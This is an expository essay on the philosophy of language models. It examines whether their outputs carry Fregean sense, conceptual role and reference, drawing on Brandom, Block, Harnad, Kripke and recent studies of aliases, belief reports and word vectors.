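# Whether Language Models Think in Concepts

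## The question and the system it is asked about

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce sentences like "Venus is a planet, so it does not shine by its own light." An astronomer who wrote that would be thinking. She would have Venus in mind, take it to be a planet, and draw a conclusion from that. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether anything similar happens when a model writes the same words. The question matters in practice because people now read a model's written reasoning to learn why it did something, assuming that the words express reasons.

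A thought is a content that can be true or false, such as that Venus is a planet. A concept is what a thinker uses to think of something as a certain kind of thing, and the same concept can be part of many thoughts. Someone with the concept of a planet can think that Venus is a planet, that Neptune is a planet, and that no planet is a star.

Having a concept takes more than sorting things reliably. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, the philosopher Brandom compares a person who reports what she observes with a thermostat that turns on the furnace at 60 degrees, a parrot trained to say "That's red" in front of red things, and a chunk of iron, which classifies its surroundings in the sense that it rusts in some and not in others. All four respond reliably to things of one kind, but only the person understands the response. Brandom, following Wilfrid Sellars, attributes the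 difference to a grasp of what follows from what. The parrot does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", or as following from "That's scarlet". A language model comes closer than the parrot to meeting this standard, since it will readily write that red things are not green, but perhaps that is only another of its vast number of trained responses.

The Venus sentence would have to meet three conditions to express thinking. First, its words would have to present what they stand for in a certain way, which the logician Gottlob Frege called their sense. "Venus" and "the second planet from the Sun" stand for the same body but differ in sense, so a person can believe something of it under one name and doubt it under the other. Second, someone would have to assert the thought, that is, put it forward as true. A quiz writer who adds "Venus is a star" to a list of wrong answers uses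 words that have a sense but asserts nothing. Third, the thinker would have to hold the thought for reasons. The astronomer bases her conclusion on Venus being a planet, and she would drop it if she learned that Venus was a star. A lucky guesser could assert the same conclusion without any reason for it.

### Two traditions on concepts

These criteria draw on two traditions with different ideas of what a concept is. Margolis and Laurence (2023) describe one of them as the default position in cognitive science in *Concepts*, their survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In this tradition, concepts are mental representations, internal symbols that a thinker builds beliefs from. Suppose Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and that these two beliefs cause her to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. The symbols for Dave, for Ben and for being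 taller recur across these beliefs. That recurrence would explain how a finite mind can think an unlimited number of thoughts, and how a physical process in the brain can also be rational.

The rival tradition treats concepts as abilities. On this view, having the concept of a cat means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Many of the tradition's defenders doubt that inner symbols explain anything. Michael Dummett argued that an inner item needs interpreting just as a word does, so positing one only moves the question of meaning back a step. Sellars and Brandom developed a social version, in which the relevant abilities are making claims to others and giving reasons for them.

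One objection to the view that concepts are mental representations comes from Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that we can sensibly say a chess computer thinks it should get its queen out early, although nothing in the machine represents that rule. Defenders of the representational view reply that treating concepts as abilities explains little about mental processes, and that the best explanation of an ability will probably involve representations anyway. On a third view, concepts are abstract objects, such as Frege's senses. Margolis and Laurence note that this view can be combined with the representational one by classifying representations according to the senses they express.

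What counts as evidence that a language model has concepts depends on what concepts are. If they are representations, the evidence is in the network's internal states, but if they are abilities exercised among other speakers, it is in what the model does over many exchanges and whether anyone can hold it to what it writes. A model might have concepts in one sense and not the other, so the dispute is not only about the word "concept".

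### How a language model produces a sentence

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its basic operation, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, set it out, is to compute for each possible next token its probability given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "Venus is a", the token "planet" should get a high probability and "sandwich" a very low one. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Producing the sentence about Venus takes about fifteen rounds.

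The probabilities depend on the network's weights, numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error. Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, give the usual measure, which reduces to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The error is about 0.7 if that probability was 0.5, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. In pretraining, an algorithm repeats the adjustment over a body of text and code that often contains trillions of words. This produces a base model, which continues a text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions.

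Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises that vector through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. As Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*, every token gets a key, which indexes the kind of information available at its position, and a value, which carries the information itself. A later token gets a query. The better the query matches an earlier key, the more of the corresponding value the network adds to the later token's vector. The vector for "it" in the Venus sentence can therefore take up information from "Venus", so that the model continues with words that suit a planet. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to earlier tokens (8 attention units in each of 80 layers, times 100 earlier positions),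 and each link carries 128 numbers. Beckmann and Butlin estimate that this model is at most a twentieth of the size of the leading models.

Developers then fine-tune the base model on sample conversations and adjust it towards the answers that human raters prefer. They train the strongest models further on problems with checkable answers, which teaches them to write a reasoning trace, text that comes before the final answer. There are many step-by-step problems that a transformer cannot solve in a single pass, but each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so the trace can carry intermediate results forward. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) cites studies of network internals in which models did use their intermediate steps.

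Many language models now also act as agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary program code that builds the prompts, runs tools such as a web browser, keeps records from one step to the next, and feeds the results back for another round without waiting for a person. The chatbots of 2022 are a poor guide to these systems. By late 2026 the strongest of them often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

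### Which thing might be thinking

"The model" can mean several things. Strictly, it is the network, an architecture and a set of weights that serves many users at once. Beckmann and Butlin report three reasons the philosopher David Chalmers gives against treating the network as the thinker: it is an abstract object, it does not change during a conversation, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts for one description of its character to fit. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because operators spread one conversation over several machines and run many conversations on one machine. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity bound to one conversational thread, with states that are at least something like beliefs and desires.

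Jonathan Birch thinks that this lasting partner in conversation is an illusion. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) quotes at length a passage in which he observes that a data centre in Vancouver might process one step of a conversation, one in Virginia the next, and one in Texas the step after that, with only the transcript to connect them. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries far more from token to token than a transcript preserves. Their best example is a rhyme by Claude. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and researchers found that a feature for "rabbit" (a direction in the network's activations that responds to one thing and helps produce text about it) was already active before the second line began. If the same model resumes on another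 server, it rebuilds nearly the same internal states from the transcript. If a different model takes over after "His hunger", it has the words but not the plan, and may well end the line on "habit". This is a good answer to Birch's point about geography, but it also counts against Chalmers's thread when a conversation switches models. Beckmann and Butlin accept that such a conversation would host one mind after another.

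They treat the character that a model presents as another serious candidate, since post-training gives the helpful assistant fairly steady traits and values. Keeling and Street go further, arguing that the character arises between the user and whatever models are involved, and that it has a mind if crediting it with beliefs and desires predicts the conversation better than any lower-level description could. Their conclusion depends on the theory that having a mind is nothing more than being predictable in this way, which they call plausible but do not try to prove. For an agent with a harness, the whole system is also a candidate, and its files and records can outlast any single conversation.

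Different candidates may meet different criteria. A sense might attach to a state of the network that lasts a fraction of a second. Assertion seems to need something that lasts long enough to respond to a challenge and withdraw the claim, so the conversation, the character or the whole system is a better fit.

### Arguments from training and from behaviour

The fact that a model was trained to predict the next token does not show that it cannot reason. A popular argument concludes that it does, on the grounds that pretraining adjusts a model only to predict tokens, so predicting tokens is all the model does. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. They say it ignores post-training, which optimises models for things other than predicting text, and confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Under the same training objective,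 a network could lower its error on the last lines of proofs by memorising proofs or by developing a procedure that works through the steps. Gomes and Shyam similarly treat next-token prediction as a method of acquiring language that implies nothing about its use. They add, rightly, that none of this shows that models do think.

That leaves behaviour and internal mechanism as evidence. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) gives a classic warning about relying on behaviour. It describes a machine, now called Blockhead, that replies from a list of conversations. Because English has a finite number of words, people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, and a very large team could in principle list all those in which one party's replies are sensible. After each message from the user, the machine picks at random a listed conversation that begins with the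 exchange so far and types its next line. It could converse sensibly for an hour on any subject, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows comes from its programmers.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process behind it, but he allows that Martians with psychological mechanisms very different from ours could be fully intelligent. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings. This disagreement parallels the one about concepts, with Block's position corresponding to that of people who examine a system's inner workings.

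Language models are not Blockheads. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty tokens. Even if only one in a billion billion made sense, a network with a trillion weights could not store a reply to each. Millière and Buckner also cite evidence that models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data, though they memorise some passages word for word. A more careful sceptic accepts this but says that models interpolate, meaning that they succeed on cases that resemble their training examples and fail where there were few similar examples.

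Testing that claim requires distinguishing performance from competence, as linguists and psychologists do. Millière and Rathkopf define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A model may perform well without competence because the test questions were in its training data, much as a student may do well by cheating. The Venus sentence alone is therefore weak evidence of competence, since text about Venus is common. The evidence would be stronger if the model drew the right conclusion about an invented planet and kept doing so when the wording changed.

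A model can also fail a test despite having the ability being tested. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank gave models pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They either asked the model which sentence was better or compared the probabilities it assigned to the two. Comparing probabilities often showed a better grasp of grammar, since giving an explicit verdict is an extra task. Similarly, a model may fail a problem when limited to a short reasoning trace but solve it when allowed a longer one. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study models use the distinction between ability and performance almost entirely to explain away success, and rarely to excuse failure.

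They also object to treating every difference from how people do a task as a defect. A network that has learned a general procedure for addition is competent at it even if no person adds that way, whereas one that only looks up memorised sums is not, because it has no method for new sums.

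## Sense in the words a model produces

Frege introduced the notion of sense in 1892 to solve a puzzle about identity. Compare two sentences:

1. The evening star is the evening star.
2. The morning star is the evening star.

Anyone who understands "The evening star is the evening star" can see that it is true without looking at the sky, but it took astronomy to establish that "The evening star is the morning star" is true. Both names stand for Venus. If a name contributed only the thing it stands for, both sentences would express the thought that Venus is identical to itself, and nobody could learn more from the second than from the first. People did learn more from the second, so a name must also contribute something else, which Frege called its sense. "The evening star" presents Venus as the bright body in the west after sunset, and "the morning star" presents it as the bright body in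 the east before sunrise.

Frege rejected the idea that the second sentence is about words and means only that two names stand for one thing. Which name goes with which thing is a matter of convention, so on that reading the sentence would inform us about how people talk and not about the sky. *Frege*, a set of teaching notes from the University of Washington, illustrates the point with a reader who finds Cicero's philosophy dull, later admires some speeches by Tully, and then hears that Cicero is Tully. She learns a fact about Roman literature, that one man wrote both.

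The argument implies that two sentences differ in sense if someone who understands both could rationally accept one and doubt the other. By this test, "The evening star is a planet" differs in sense from "The morning star is a planet" but not from "The evening star is one of the planets."

Differences in sense also affect whether reports of belief are true. Normally, swapping one name for another that stands for the same thing leaves a true sentence true. If the evening star has no moons, neither does the morning star. But Ann may believe that the evening star is a planet without believing that the morning star is one. Frege explained this by proposing that words after "Ann believes that" stand for their usual sense instead of their usual reference. The two names then stand for different things, so swapping them may make a true sentence false.

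Different people can grasp the same sense, whereas a mental image is private to one person. Frege compared a sense to the image inside a telescope pointed at the moon. The moon stands for the reference, and the image on the observer's retina stands for her private idea. The image in the telescope shows the moon from only one side, but anyone who looks through the eyepiece can see that image. Suppose Ann associates the evening star with a childhood holiday and Ben associates it with nothing. If such associations were the sense, Ann and Ben would not disagree when she says that the evening star is a planet and he denies it, because they would have different thoughts in mind. So a language model's words could have sense even if the model has no mental images.

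### Ann and the evening star

Suppose a model reads a story in which Ann believes the evening star is a planet. She has also seen the morning star, but she has no view about what it is and does not know that both are Venus. The model's answers to a few questions would show what it keeps track of.

| Question | Tracks only words | Tracks only the object | Tracks sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evening star has no moons. Does the morning star have any? | Cannot tell | No | No |
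| Does Ann believe that the morning star is a planet? | Cannot tell | Yes | No |
| Does Ann believe that the evening star is one of the planets? | Cannot tell | Yes | Yes |
| Ann wants to photograph a planet. When should we expect her to set up her camera? | Cannot tell | At dusk or before dawn | At dusk |

If Ann then reads that the two are the same body, a model that tracks sense should predict that she will conclude that the morning star is a planet. Here too, a serious test would use an invented planet with invented names.

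The second question is ambiguous. An astronomer might say "Ann believes the morning star is a planet" and mean only that Ann believes this of the body we call the morning star. Philosophers call this the de re reading. The de dicto reading keeps to Ann's own way of thinking. A model that answers "yes" may have taken the question de re, so the tester has to rule that out, for instance by asking what Ann herself would say. *Reasoning about Ambiguous Definite Descriptions* (2023) introduced a benchmark built on this ambiguity. Models of the time could not resolve it reliably and did worst on the de re cases.

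Experimenters have rarely tested models on belief reports that use two names for one thing. Recent work mostly tests the easier skill of keeping what a person believes apart from what is true. In *Belief in the Machine* (2024), models averaged about 80.7% correct when a false belief belonged to a third person such as James or Mary, but 54.4% when it belonged to the speaker. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) used stories in which Anna believes a cup is blue but it is really another colour. By intervening on the internal states of open models, the researchers traced the separation to the way the network routes information through a slot that both colours share. A model could pass all these tests and still swap two names for one thing inside a belief report, because the stories give Anna only one way of thinking of the cup.

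Another experiment puts models in something like Ann's position. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) took 14,672 facts from the database Wikidata and used Wikipedia's redirect pages to find other names for the people and things in them. This gave them 15,888 pairs of questions that differed only in the name. Thirteen models answered the questions from memory. One of them, Pythia-12B, answered that David Guetta is a DJ but that Jack Back, his pseudonym, is an actor. It also got a player's sport wrong when the question called him José García Castro but right when it called him Pepillo II. Changes of spelling and punctuation seldom mattered, while aliases and abbreviations mattered much more.

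Such flips have two possible explanations. The model may represent one man in two ways and lack the information that they represent the same man, like a football fan who has never heard that Pelé is Edson Arantes do Nascimento. Or its facts may be attached to strings of letters. Nishida and colleagues have some evidence against the second explanation in its pure form, because accuracy depended on how often the training text mentioned the person under any name, not just the name in the question. A better test would be to tell the model that both names belong to one man and see whether it then gives the same answer under both. None of the thirteen models is close to the best ones of late 2026, which may have learned many more aliases.

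Frege's test also assumes a thinker who is otherwise fairly consistent. If a model changes its answer whenever the wording changes, the test will count each wording as having a different sense. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) examined inconsistencies such as giving an event a 60% chance and then turning down a bet on it at 2:1 odds, and found that they were substantially less common in the most capable models. The test should therefore be more informative about those models than about the small ones whose internals researchers usually study.

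### Word vectors

If a model tracks sense, the obvious place to look for that information is the vector that the network computes for each token. The idea behind such vectors is older than transformers. In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Linguists now call this the distributional hypothesis.

A toy example shows how it works. Suppose a program counts how often each of three expressions occurs near the words "dusk", "dawn" and "orbit", and gets these results:

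- evening star: (4, 1, 2)
- morning star: (1, 4, 2)
- Mars: (2, 2, 4)

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top line is the sum of the products of the matching numbers, and the bottom line is the product of the two vectors' lengths. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. For "the evening star" and "the morning star", the top line is 4×1 + 1×4 + 2×2 = 12. Both vectors have length √21, so the similarity is 12/21, or about 0.57. For "the evening star" and "Mars", the top line is 18 and the lengths are √21 and √24, so the similarity is about 0.80. On these invented counts, "the evening star" is more similar to "Mars" than to "the morning star", even though the evening star and the morning star are the same planet.

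Similarity of use is therefore a poor guide to reference, and it does not amount to sense either. "Hot" and "cold" occur in much the same contexts, but nobody who understands them would accept "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold" together. Similarity also comes in degrees, whereas a rational person either can or cannot accept one sentence and doubt another. Finally, a similarity score of 0.57 does not determine which planet a word refers to.

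The vectors in a transformer are much richer than these counts, with thousands of numbers each. Because attention adjusts them to the earlier tokens, the vector for "the evening star" could in principle change in the right way after "Ann believes that". Wu, Merrill and colleagues looked for this kind of difference in GPT-2-XL and BERT-large in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), one of the few direct tests of substitution. They paired "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" with "She wants to meet the first person in space", which can differ in truth, and "He speaks Lao" with "He speaks the official language of Laos", which cannot. They trained a small classifier on the models' vectors to distinguish the two kinds of pair. It scored 100% when it could rely on the verb alone. When every sentence joined a "wants" clause to a "speaks" clause, so that it mattered which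 clause contained the swap, it scored 50.4% on one model and 51.0% on the other, about the same as guessing. Cosine similarity did not separate the two kinds of pair either.

Both models are tiny by present standards, and a simple classifier can miss information that the network uses, so the result is weak evidence about current systems. But it shows that a network can write passable English even when this distinction is hard to find in its vectors.

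Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, is more optimistic about vectors. He draws eight properties of sense from Frege's writings and argues that a model's vector space fits nearly all of them. A name can have a sense without standing for anything, and a network can compute a vector for "Odysseus" whether or not he existed. The senses of the parts determine the sense of a sentence, just as the vectors of the words determine the model's representation of it. A word's sense and its vector both stay the same within one context. Senses are public, and anyone with access to a model can inspect its vectors. Schüle expects models with similar training to have similar vectors. He thinks people might dispute only one property, that anyone sufficiently familiar with a language grasps its senses, because some deny that models have this familiarity.

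Schüle thinks Bertrand Russell's theory of meaning suits models less well. Russell analysed "The present king of France is bald" into three claims: France has a king, it has no more than one, and whoever is its king is bald. The first claim is false, so the sentence is false, and the phrase "the present king of France" needs no meaning of its own. For Russell, understanding a sentence means uncovering its logical form, and some of its words must stand for things the speaker knows directly, such as what she now perceives. A text-only model perceives nothing and does not break sentences down into logical form, though Schüle allows that someone might be able to recover it from the model's vectors.

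The comparison with Frege shows that vectors could carry senses, but the properties on Schüle's list are too common to show that they do. Any fixed procedure gives the same output for the same word in the same context, and even a phone book is open to inspection. The list also leaves out what a rational person can accept and doubt, the test that led Frege to senses.

Michael Dummett described a sense as a way of determining a reference, and models can be tested for that. Evelo, Fowlie and Paperno (2026), in *Language Models Can Resolve Reference Compositionally, But It's Not Their Native Strength*, gave models a description of six imaginary people and their relationships, along with phrases such as "Amber's parent's friend". One task was to write a formula for how the phrase picks someone out, friend(parent(amber)), and the other was to name the person. Five models averaged 95.0% on formulas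 and 79.8% on people. Human participants, who saw only the shortest phrases, scored 71.1% on formulas and 82.8% on people. In plain English, the formula task requires little more than rearranging words and adding brackets, but the researchers also ran a version with arbitrary letters, in which the correct formula was x(k(h)). The models' scores on that version work out at about 93% on formulas and 66% on people.

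So the models were better at writing the procedure down than at carrying it out. On Dummett's account, this is a partial grasp of sense, because someone who has a way of finding a person should usually be able to find them. The weakness may not last, because the gap widened with longer phrases in the ordinary models but stayed fairly small in those trained to reason before answering.

### Meaning as conceptual role

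Another proposal is that a state gets its meaning from its conceptual role, the pattern of its causal and inferential links to other states. This handles Frege's puzzle well, because two names with the same reference can differ in role. Ann's thoughts about the evening star lead her to look west after sunset, but her thoughts about the morning star do not.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that models probably have meaning of this kind. They point out that people understand "justice", which has no clear referent, and "perpetual motion machine", which cannot have one. Their main example is the postage stamp. A country could issue stamps made of clear glass, or too small to see, or larger than a house for very large packages. Nobody who knows the term has considered all these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the concept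 cannot come from its referents. The strange stamps share a role, which is that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to get the letter delivered. Likewise, the equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without defining any of them, and students can think with it while knowing almost nothing about what mass is physically.

They think a model can learn these roles from text because the roles helped to produce the text. Physicists worked out gravity from the movements of the moon, and a model might similarly infer how people's concepts are connected from what they write. As evidence, they cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the structure of colour space (which colours are close to which). They still count reference as one part of a concept's role, but an optional one.

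One objection that Millière and Buckner list is holism. If all of a state's links make up its meaning, a change to any link changes the meaning. Ann would acquire a new concept of Venus on learning that it has no moons, and a developer who fine-tuned a model would replace all its concepts. Piantadosi and Hill's discussion of water suggests a reply. People had a concept of water long before anyone knew that it was H₂O, and the discovery enriched that concept by linking it to hydrogen and oxygen. Roles can be more or less alike, so a concept can survive some change. This reply explains how understanding grows, but it doesn't fully explain disagreement. If Ben denies a thought that merely resembles the one Ann accepts, they could both be right. A defender could say instead that only some links fix the meaning, for example that the evening star appears after sunset but not that it has no moons.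 Philosophers have never agreed on which links those are.

Role alone also doesn't seem to determine what would make a sentence true. A planet in a distant solar system could match Venus in every respect mentioned in a model's training text. The links among the model's states would then fit that planet as well as they fit Venus. If that planet then captured a moon, "Venus has no moons" would still be true, and the links don't explain why. The usual reply is that role supplies the sense and something else, such as the causal history of the name, supplies the reference. This is reasonable, but it gives up Frege's idea that sense determines reference.

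Millière and Buckner think the most critical objection is that models may have learned correlations instead of inferential roles. "Salt" makes "pepper" likely, but the presence of salt doesn't imply anything about pepper. "Scarlet" also makes "red" likely, and anything scarlet must be red. A model trained to predict text could in principle treat both links the same way. They add that Block's conceptual roles also connect thoughts to perception and action, which models lack in any straightforward sense.

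That last point has less force against current systems, many of which take in images and act through tools. As for correlation, the training objective does not settle what a network has learned, but we can test this by changing a premise. A model that learns that a newly discovered body is scarlet should conclude that it is red, and should drop that conclusion if the report turns out to be mistaken. It should conclude nothing about pepper from the presence of salt. Piantadosi and Hill regard the matter as empirical and think the evidence so far supports a partial yes. However, some of that evidence consists of similarities between vectors and human judgements, which correlation alone might produce. They also cite success on unfamiliar reasoning problems, which is better evidence, but even that would not satisfy philosophers who, like Brandom, tie inferential role to what speakers owe one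 another.

### Sharing a concept with a machine

The worry about holism is easier to handle if we distinguish content, cognitive significance and conception. Two concepts have the same content if they stand for the same thing. They have the same cognitive significance if it is immediately obvious to the thinker that they stand for the same thing. A conception is the information a thinker connects with a concept. Ann's two concepts of Venus have the same content but differ in cognitive significance. A Leibniz scholar and a new student have very different conceptions of Leibniz, but they can still talk with each other about him. What Ann learns about moons changes only her conception of Venus.

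A person and a machine could therefore share a concept without having the same conception of it. Suppose a patient types "I have a headache" to a medical chatbot. The model may associate the word "headache" with far more information about causes and treatments than she does, and it has presumably never had a headache. But lacking an experience does not seem to prevent understanding the word for it. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, earned a degree and wrote books in English, and it is hard to believe that she did not understand the word "red".

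It is harder for a model's word to have the same content as a person's. Tyler Burge described a patient who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, since arthritis affects only joints, but his word still stands for arthritis because he accepts correction from doctors. A model's word might also stand for arthritis if the model corrected its use in the same way. But on theories such as Ruth Millikan's, what a state represents depends on what the system is for. A base model's only function is to continue text, so its states might represent the word "arthritis" rather than the disease. A model further trained to diagnose patients has a function that concerns the disease itself.

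Sameness of content is still not enough for understanding, as an example of Brian Loar's shows. Two people are watching a man on television without realising that they also see him on the train every morning. One says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and the other takes her to mean the man on the train. The listener has the right man in mind but has still misunderstood her. Sharing a public word usually prevents this, because each speaker assumes that the other uses the word in the same way. The results on aliases suggest that a model could still go wrong when one person has two names. A user who takes it as obvious that David Guetta and Jack Back are the same man may ask about him under both names, and a model that does not connect the names will answer as if she had asked about two people.

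## Reference to things outside the text

A model that learns that David Guetta and Jack Back are the same man has only connected words with other words. For its sentences about him to be true or false, something also has to connect the names with the man. Many philosophers and linguists doubt that a system trained on text can make that connection.

The doubt is older than language models. In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a program that manipulates them by explicit rules could have a meaning that did not depend on the people who read them. He called this the symbol grounding problem. To illustrate it, he imagined a system that has to learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The system looks up a string of shapes, finds more shapes, and looks those up, without ever reaching anything outside the dictionary.

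Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that networks face the same difficulty. The networks' vectors are less arbitrary than symbols, since they reflect how people use words, but they still come from text. Researchers use "grounding" for several things, including links to the senses and common ground between speakers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only reference matters here. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees on this point but considers the problem unsolved.

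Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. They defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. A more recent argument is based on intentions instead of contact with the world.

### An argument that the outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue as follows:

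1. A string of words has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has certain intentions, and certain beliefs about what the words mean.
2. Language models do not have intentions or beliefs of this kind.
3. Therefore, the strings that language models produce have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with cases of ambiguity. In one, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they naturally take her to mean that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If that is right, her intention settled what "bat" stood for, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her differently.

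They then extend the point to words that seem unambiguous. "Boot" stands for footwear in Canada but can also stand for part of a car in Britain, so a speaker's intention helps determine which variety of English she is using. More generally, marks and sounds could belong to any number of possible languages. Sita need not think about any of this. She only needs a separate concept for each meaning of "bat", one of which explains why she used the word.

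The second premise depends on claims about how models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. They note that engineers can train a transformer on protein sequences or brain scans as well as on English, and conclude that the model cannot register that its vectors stand for words. Training teaches it only to predict tokens. And because the model picks tokens partly at random, it may give inconsistent answers to the same question, whereas the sentences Sita chooses between all express the same thought.

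Some of this is wrong or beside the point. "Bat" has the same vector only at the input to the first layer, after which attention revises it to fit the context. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, describes how older word vectors combined the two senses of a word like "bank", and how transformers overcome this. A network trained on English also ends up with very different weights from one trained on proteins, even if the architecture is the same. The appeal to training comes close to the redescription fallacy. A model's state for the flying animal may still not amount to an intention. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only an inner state that corresponds to one meaning and explains the speaker's choice of word, and whether a network has such states is an empirical question.

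They also answer philosophers who think that meaning comes from conceptual role and needs no link to the world. Suppose a model reliably infers "A and B" from A and B, and infers each of them from "A and B". An AND gate, a circuit that switches on only when both of its inputs are on, has the same structure. The pattern amounts to the meaning of "and" only if A and B can be true or false, and the dispute is about whether a model's sentences can be true or false. A defender of conceptual role could reply that no word has its meaning alone, that the links among thousands of words rule out far more interpretations than the links of "and" do, and that an AND gate has no comparable set of links.

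Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from chatbots. They compare a model's output to an ant's trail in the sand that happens to form an English sentence. A reader can give the output what they call ersatz meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot answers, "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." In their view, there is no fact about what "bat" stands for here. The user takes it to stand for the animal, because otherwise the sentence would be irrelevant and obviously false, and so forms a true belief.

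This explains how the user chooses an interpretation, but it doesn't explain why chatbots' sentences, unlike an ant's, so often turn out true when people interpret them that way. Presumably part of the explanation is that people who knew about bats wrote the training text, and the model retained much of their information. That is close to the kind of causal link other philosophers think is enough for reference.

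### Chains of use

Those philosophers are externalists, who hold that what a word stands for depends largely on facts outside the speaker's mind. This has been the dominant view in the philosophy of language since the 1980s. In Saul Kripke's version, someone gives a thing a name, and the name then passes from speaker to speaker. Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), stress how little this requires of a speaker late in the chain, who can refer to the thing even if she is radically wrong about it.

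Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) apply the idea to models in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* They imagine a student, Luke, who first hears of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano when he reads that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel, even though his only substantial belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel.

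A model trained on the sentence that Luke read would be in much the same position. Its input is a string of symbols whose history leads back to Peano, whether or not the model can trace it. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that whether models can refer depends on whether they belong to our linguistic community, and they leave that question open. They also describe Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. If he learned to write sensible messages, most people would accept that his "Peano" refers to Peano. The case shows that reference does not require seeing or touching things. It is less clear that the case supports the claim that models can refer, because Izzy is a human being who writes "Get me out of here!" and presumably wants to get out.

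Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that an ignorant speaker can refer, but they point out that Kripke himself required someone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives that name to her pet aardvark, she is not referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be slight, since children use names successfully without a clear idea of a linguistic community. They do not claim to know whether models have even this intention.

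Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can take the place of the intention. On Koch's reading, Kripke's requirement serves to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. People do this by intending to, whereas engineers build models to pick up words from texts and apply them in just the same way. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, disputes that models apply words in the same way, because they learn from statistical patterns in a vector space, which does not appear to be how people learn. Some of the training texts also record people apologising, or calling a beach ball in front of them red, and Green doubts that a model can use words in those ways. However, Koch only needs the reference to stay the same, and a Leibniz scholar and a new student refer to the same man even though they use Leibniz's name differently.

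Green reaches a similar conclusion more simply. A person can say the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" with some feel for its grammar but without knowing that it means "the dog barks." The words still have their usual meaning when she says them, whereas dust that happened to settle in the same shape would not contain words. Since models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they too produce real words with their standard meanings, including names that refer.

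Jessica Pepp drops the intention requirement. Millière and Buckner report that she argues from children's use of language and from cases of involuntary reference that mechanical repetition can pass reference on. The aardvark example doesn't refute her, because the owner breaks the link with the emperor by starting a new use of the name, and a model that answers a question about Waterloo doesn't start a new use. Green objects that if a woman told us she hadn't meant anyone by "Barack Obama", we would be less confident that she had referred to him. That is a good reason to doubt that she referred to him, but by the reasoning of the Swahili example, her words still did.

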